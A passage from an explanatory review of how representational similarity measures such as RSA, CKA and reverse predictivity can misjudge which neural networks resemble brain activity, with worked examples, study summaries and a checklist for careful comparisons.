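| dog–plane | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| cat–ship | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| dog–ship | 6 | 6 | 6 |

On the ordinary pictures, the squared differences in rank add up to 4, so the RSA score is 1 − 24/210, or 0.89, and the two observers pick the same odd one out from all four triples. On the edited pictures, the sum is 40, the score is −0.14, and they disagree on every triple. The observers are the same in both tests, but the ordinary pictures didn't reveal the difference between them.

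Dujmović and colleagues tested the idea with a feature that is easier to control than texture. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. They trained other networks on the same pictures with one pixel altered, in a position that indicated the category. These networks learned to use only that pixel. They classified the pictures perfectly when it was present, but no better than chance when it was absent.

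The researchers then varied the layout of the ten positions. In one version, they placed pixels close together for categories that the ordinary network represented as similar. The pixel-reading network scored about as high on RSA against the ordinary network as a second ordinary network would. When the positions were unrelated to the ordinary network's similarities, the score was much lower.

The same method also worked with recordings from the inferotemporal cortex of two monkeys. The researchers placed a small white patch on each picture according to how similarly the neurons responded to its category and to the others. A network that used only the patch matched the neurons as well as a network trained on ImageNet did.

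In both experiments, the researchers had copied the target's own distances into the pictures, which wouldn't happen by accident. But in their last experiment, they positioned the pixels without consulting any brain data. They used pictures from six categories: human and animal faces, human and animal bodies, and natural and artificial objects. They put the pixels for animate things nearer to one another than to those for inanimate things, and the pixels for faces nearer to one another than to those for bodies. With this arrangement, a pixel-reading network matched human fMRI responses as well as an ordinary network did. With random positions, it matched them significantly worse.

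Any feature that follows the broad hierarchy of categories could therefore produce a high score. Texture and colour probably follow it, since cats look more like dogs than like ships in almost every way. Dujmović and colleagues showed that texture could explain the high scores of ordinary networks, but they did not test texture itself.

Whether this is a flaw depends partly on what a representation is. Some philosophers hold that a representation gets its content from its relations to other representations in the same system. On that view, two systems with the same table of distances do represent things in the same way, and the pixel-reading network is not a counterexample. But predicting how a network will handle a new picture requires knowing which features it uses, because two systems can have nearly the same table until the pictures change, as the two invented observers did until the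 cat's fur was changed.

Dujmović and colleagues still think RSA is useful for rejecting models, because a correct model must reproduce the brain's distances. But they think it is poor at selecting the correct one, because incorrect models can reproduce those distances too.

### Features with unequal variance

Most similarity measures weight a feature by how much it makes activity vary, but that is a poor guide to how much the feature matters. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) found that features equally important to a network's computation can account for very different shares of the variance in its activity.

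Suppose a network has to name a dog, a fish, a truck and a boat. It needs two features, which matter equally: whether something is an animal or a vehicle, and whether it belongs on land or in water. But the network represents the first with values of ±3 and the second with ±1, so the first accounts for 90% of the variance. We can compare this network with two damaged versions, one that has lost the first feature and one that has lost the second.

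| Damaged network | Can still tell apart | CKA with the full network | Procrustes R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps animal or vehicle | dog from truck, but not dog from fish | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Keeps land or water | dog from fish, but not dog from truck | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Each damaged network has lost half of what the task requires, so it could name only half of the objects correctly. One of them still has a nearly perfect CKA score. If the full network were a brain, a researcher might conclude that this damaged network was an excellent model of it and the other was worthless.

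This also makes similarity scores risky to optimise. Cloos and colleagues showed that optimisation can raise such scores without making a representation capture the task variables, the quantities that a system must track to do its task. In the example, an optimiser could reach a CKA of 0.99 from the first feature alone and would gain almost nothing by adding the second. No fixed score is high enough to guarantee that a model has captured the task variables. This is another reason to test a more aligned model on something other than the score that its training raised.

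### Predicting the network from the brain

Several recent methods try to detect mismatches that a single score misses. Researchers normally use a network's units to predict neurons, and one of these methods reverses the direction. Suppose the recorded neurons carry two features, and a network carries those two plus two more that the brain doesn't use. The network can predict every neuron, so its score is perfect, but the neurons can predict only two of the network's four features.

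*Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) tested prediction in both directions between networks and neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of macaques. Networks that explained about half of the variance in the neurons' responses often contained many units that those responses could not predict. Between two monkeys, prediction worked about equally well in both directions. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the main image set contained 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object on various backgrounds. Another 300 images showed the same objects as outlines, drawings and other artistic variations.

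A recording covers only a small sample of neurons, so some model units may look unpredictable because the researchers missed the neurons that would have predicted them. But predictions between monkeys were symmetric even though those recordings were incomplete too, so missed neurons are probably not the whole explanation. The units that the neurons could predict were also better at predicting behaviour, which suggests that the method separates the parts of the network that matter for matching primates from the parts that don't.

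The asymmetry depends on how a network is trained. In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) trained SimCLR networks without brain data, adding a penalty that controls how quickly variance falls from the largest direction to the smaller ones. If the variance of direction $i$ is roughly proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, a larger $\alpha$ concentrates the variance in fewer directions. For the networks with the largest $\alpha$, the neurons explained 29% of the variance in the units, up from 12%.

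Prediction in the usual direction got worse. The researchers combine the two directions in one index,

$$\mathrm{BPI} = \frac{2\,R_{\text{fwd}}\,R_{\text{rev}}}{R_{\text{fwd}} + R_{\text{rev}}},$$

which rose from about 20% to 31%. They call the loss in forward prediction modest, but their figures suggest otherwise. With a reverse score of 12%, an index of 20% requires a forward score of about 60%, and with 29% and 31% the forward score is about 33%. These are rough estimates, because the published values are rounded summaries of groups of networks, but the loss seems to be large.

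The gain may not mean that the networks became more brain-like either. Their effective dimensionality fell, and a network with fewer effective dimensions is easier to predict from almost anything. In the example with four features, deleting the two that the brain lacks would make reverse prediction perfect, but so would keeping only one that the brain has. The one-feature network would be a worse model of the brain, so studies need to report the two directions separately as well as in one index.

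### Patterns across brain regions

A model can also match a brain region to the right degree but for the wrong reasons. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with fMRI recordings of ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. For most brain regions, several quite different models effectively tied for first place, with average scores within the 95% confidence interval of the best model's score. The top models included two versions of CLIP, a model trained to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes, and V-JEPA 2, which learns from unlabelled video.

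The researchers broke the ties by looking at how each model matched the other regions. For a set of activity $\phi$, which can come from a brain region or a layer of a model, they list its alignment score $M$ with each of another person's regions $\psi^1, \dots, \psi^N$:

$$\alpha(\phi) = \big[M(\phi,\psi^1),\, M(\phi,\psi^2),\, \dots,\, M(\phi,\psi^N)\big].$$

They then correlate the model's list with the list for the brain region it is supposed to resemble. Suppose one person's V4, a mid-level visual area, has scores of 0.5 with another person's V4, 0.4 with their V2 and 0.2 with a region that responds to faces. A model layer that scores 0.5, 0.3 and 0.45 with the same regions matches V4 equally well, but the two lists correlate at only 0.05. The layer matches the face region nearly as well as it matches V4, whereas a person's V4 matches the face region much less well.

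These patterns were very stable from person to person, but even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce them, and models with tied scores differed sharply. A model that scores high through something all visual regions share, such as a response to the amount of movement, would probably fail this test because it would match all the regions too evenly.

Höfling and colleagues distinguish using a model as a tool from proposing it as an account of how the visual cortex works. Someone who only wants to predict brain responses to a new video can use whichever model predicts best. Proposing a model as an account of the visual cortex requires stronger evidence than tied scores can provide.

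### Which parts of a response a model recovers

Prediction accuracy is an average over a whole pattern of brain activity, so two models can have the same accuracy but get different parts of the pattern right. Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) separate these parts in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, using fMRI responses from visual areas V1 to V4 in eight people who had each seen the same 515 photographs at least three times.

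They first split the repeated responses to each photograph into two halves and found the directions in a person's activity that one half reliably predicted in the other. This removes most of the noise, which differs between viewings. Few directions were left, and the first three carried 88.6% of the total weight on average. The researchers then predicted the person's activity from a model or from another person's brain, and measured how much of each direction the prediction contained. For the leading $k$ directions, the score is a weighted average:

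$$C_k = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\omega_j\,\lVert Q^\top u_j\rVert^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\omega_j}.$$

Here $u_j$ is a direction and $\omega_j$ is its weight, which is larger for more reproducible directions. The columns of $Q$ span the patterns that the prediction can produce. Each squared term is 1 if the prediction fully covers the direction and 0 if the prediction misses it entirely. Predictions from other people's brains scored 0.96 for the first direction and 0.87 for the first ten.

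Nakamura and colleagues also compared trained networks with untrained copies, whose weights were still random. In 29 pairs, prediction accuracy differed by only 0.002 on average, but the trained network recovered more of the reproducible directions, by 0.149 on average. A benchmark that reported only accuracy would have rated the two networks as equally brain-like.

To judge whether such differences are large, the researchers looked at pairs of human brains that predicted a third person's activity equally well. Only 10% of these pairs differed by more than 0.035, compared with 23 of the 29 network pairs. In 21 of those 23, the trained network did better.

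An untrained network recognises nothing, so a measure that ranks it level with a trained one is missing something important, at least in areas V1 to V4. These areas respond to fairly simple properties such as edges, which even random filters pick up to some extent. The problem may be smaller in the inferotemporal cortex, which this study did not cover. The method also does not identify what any direction stands for, so it can show that a model lacks part of the response but not what that part does.

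### What a careful alignment claim needs

These failures have different causes, so no single check catches them all. A study that calls one model more human-like than another now needs at least five things:

- **Several measures.** Researchers should report a score without fitting alongside any fitted one, because the two answer different questions. Without fitting, the ViT-L/16 is six points ahead of CLIP on THINGS, and with a full matrix they are level. For brain data, the scores should include prediction in both directions.
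- **Controlled stimuli.** Some of the pictures should separate features that usually go together, such as shape and texture. Others should be ones on which the candidate models disagree. Avitan and Golan expect such pictures to help more than simply collecting more random triples, since most reasonable models will agree about a dog, a cat and a ship.
- **Held-out concepts.** A fitted model has to predict judgments about objects it was not fitted to, and not just new combinations of familiar ones. This guards against memorising, but the recovery test used held-out images throughout and still often named the wrong network.
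- **A human-to-human baseline.** *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes that a model's internal activity should be as close to a person's as another person's is. The baseline is only as good as the measure behind it. In the video study, the best models matched or exceeded the agreement between two people's brains when the researchers used fitted linear predictions, though most of those models failed to reproduce the patterns across regions.
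- **A recovery test.** Researchers can simulate their own study before collecting any data, with their own candidate models, number of answers and level of noise. If the simulation identifies the right model only half of the time, they need more informative stimuli or a less flexible measure. Otherwise, they should report a group of models that they can't tell apart instead of a winner.
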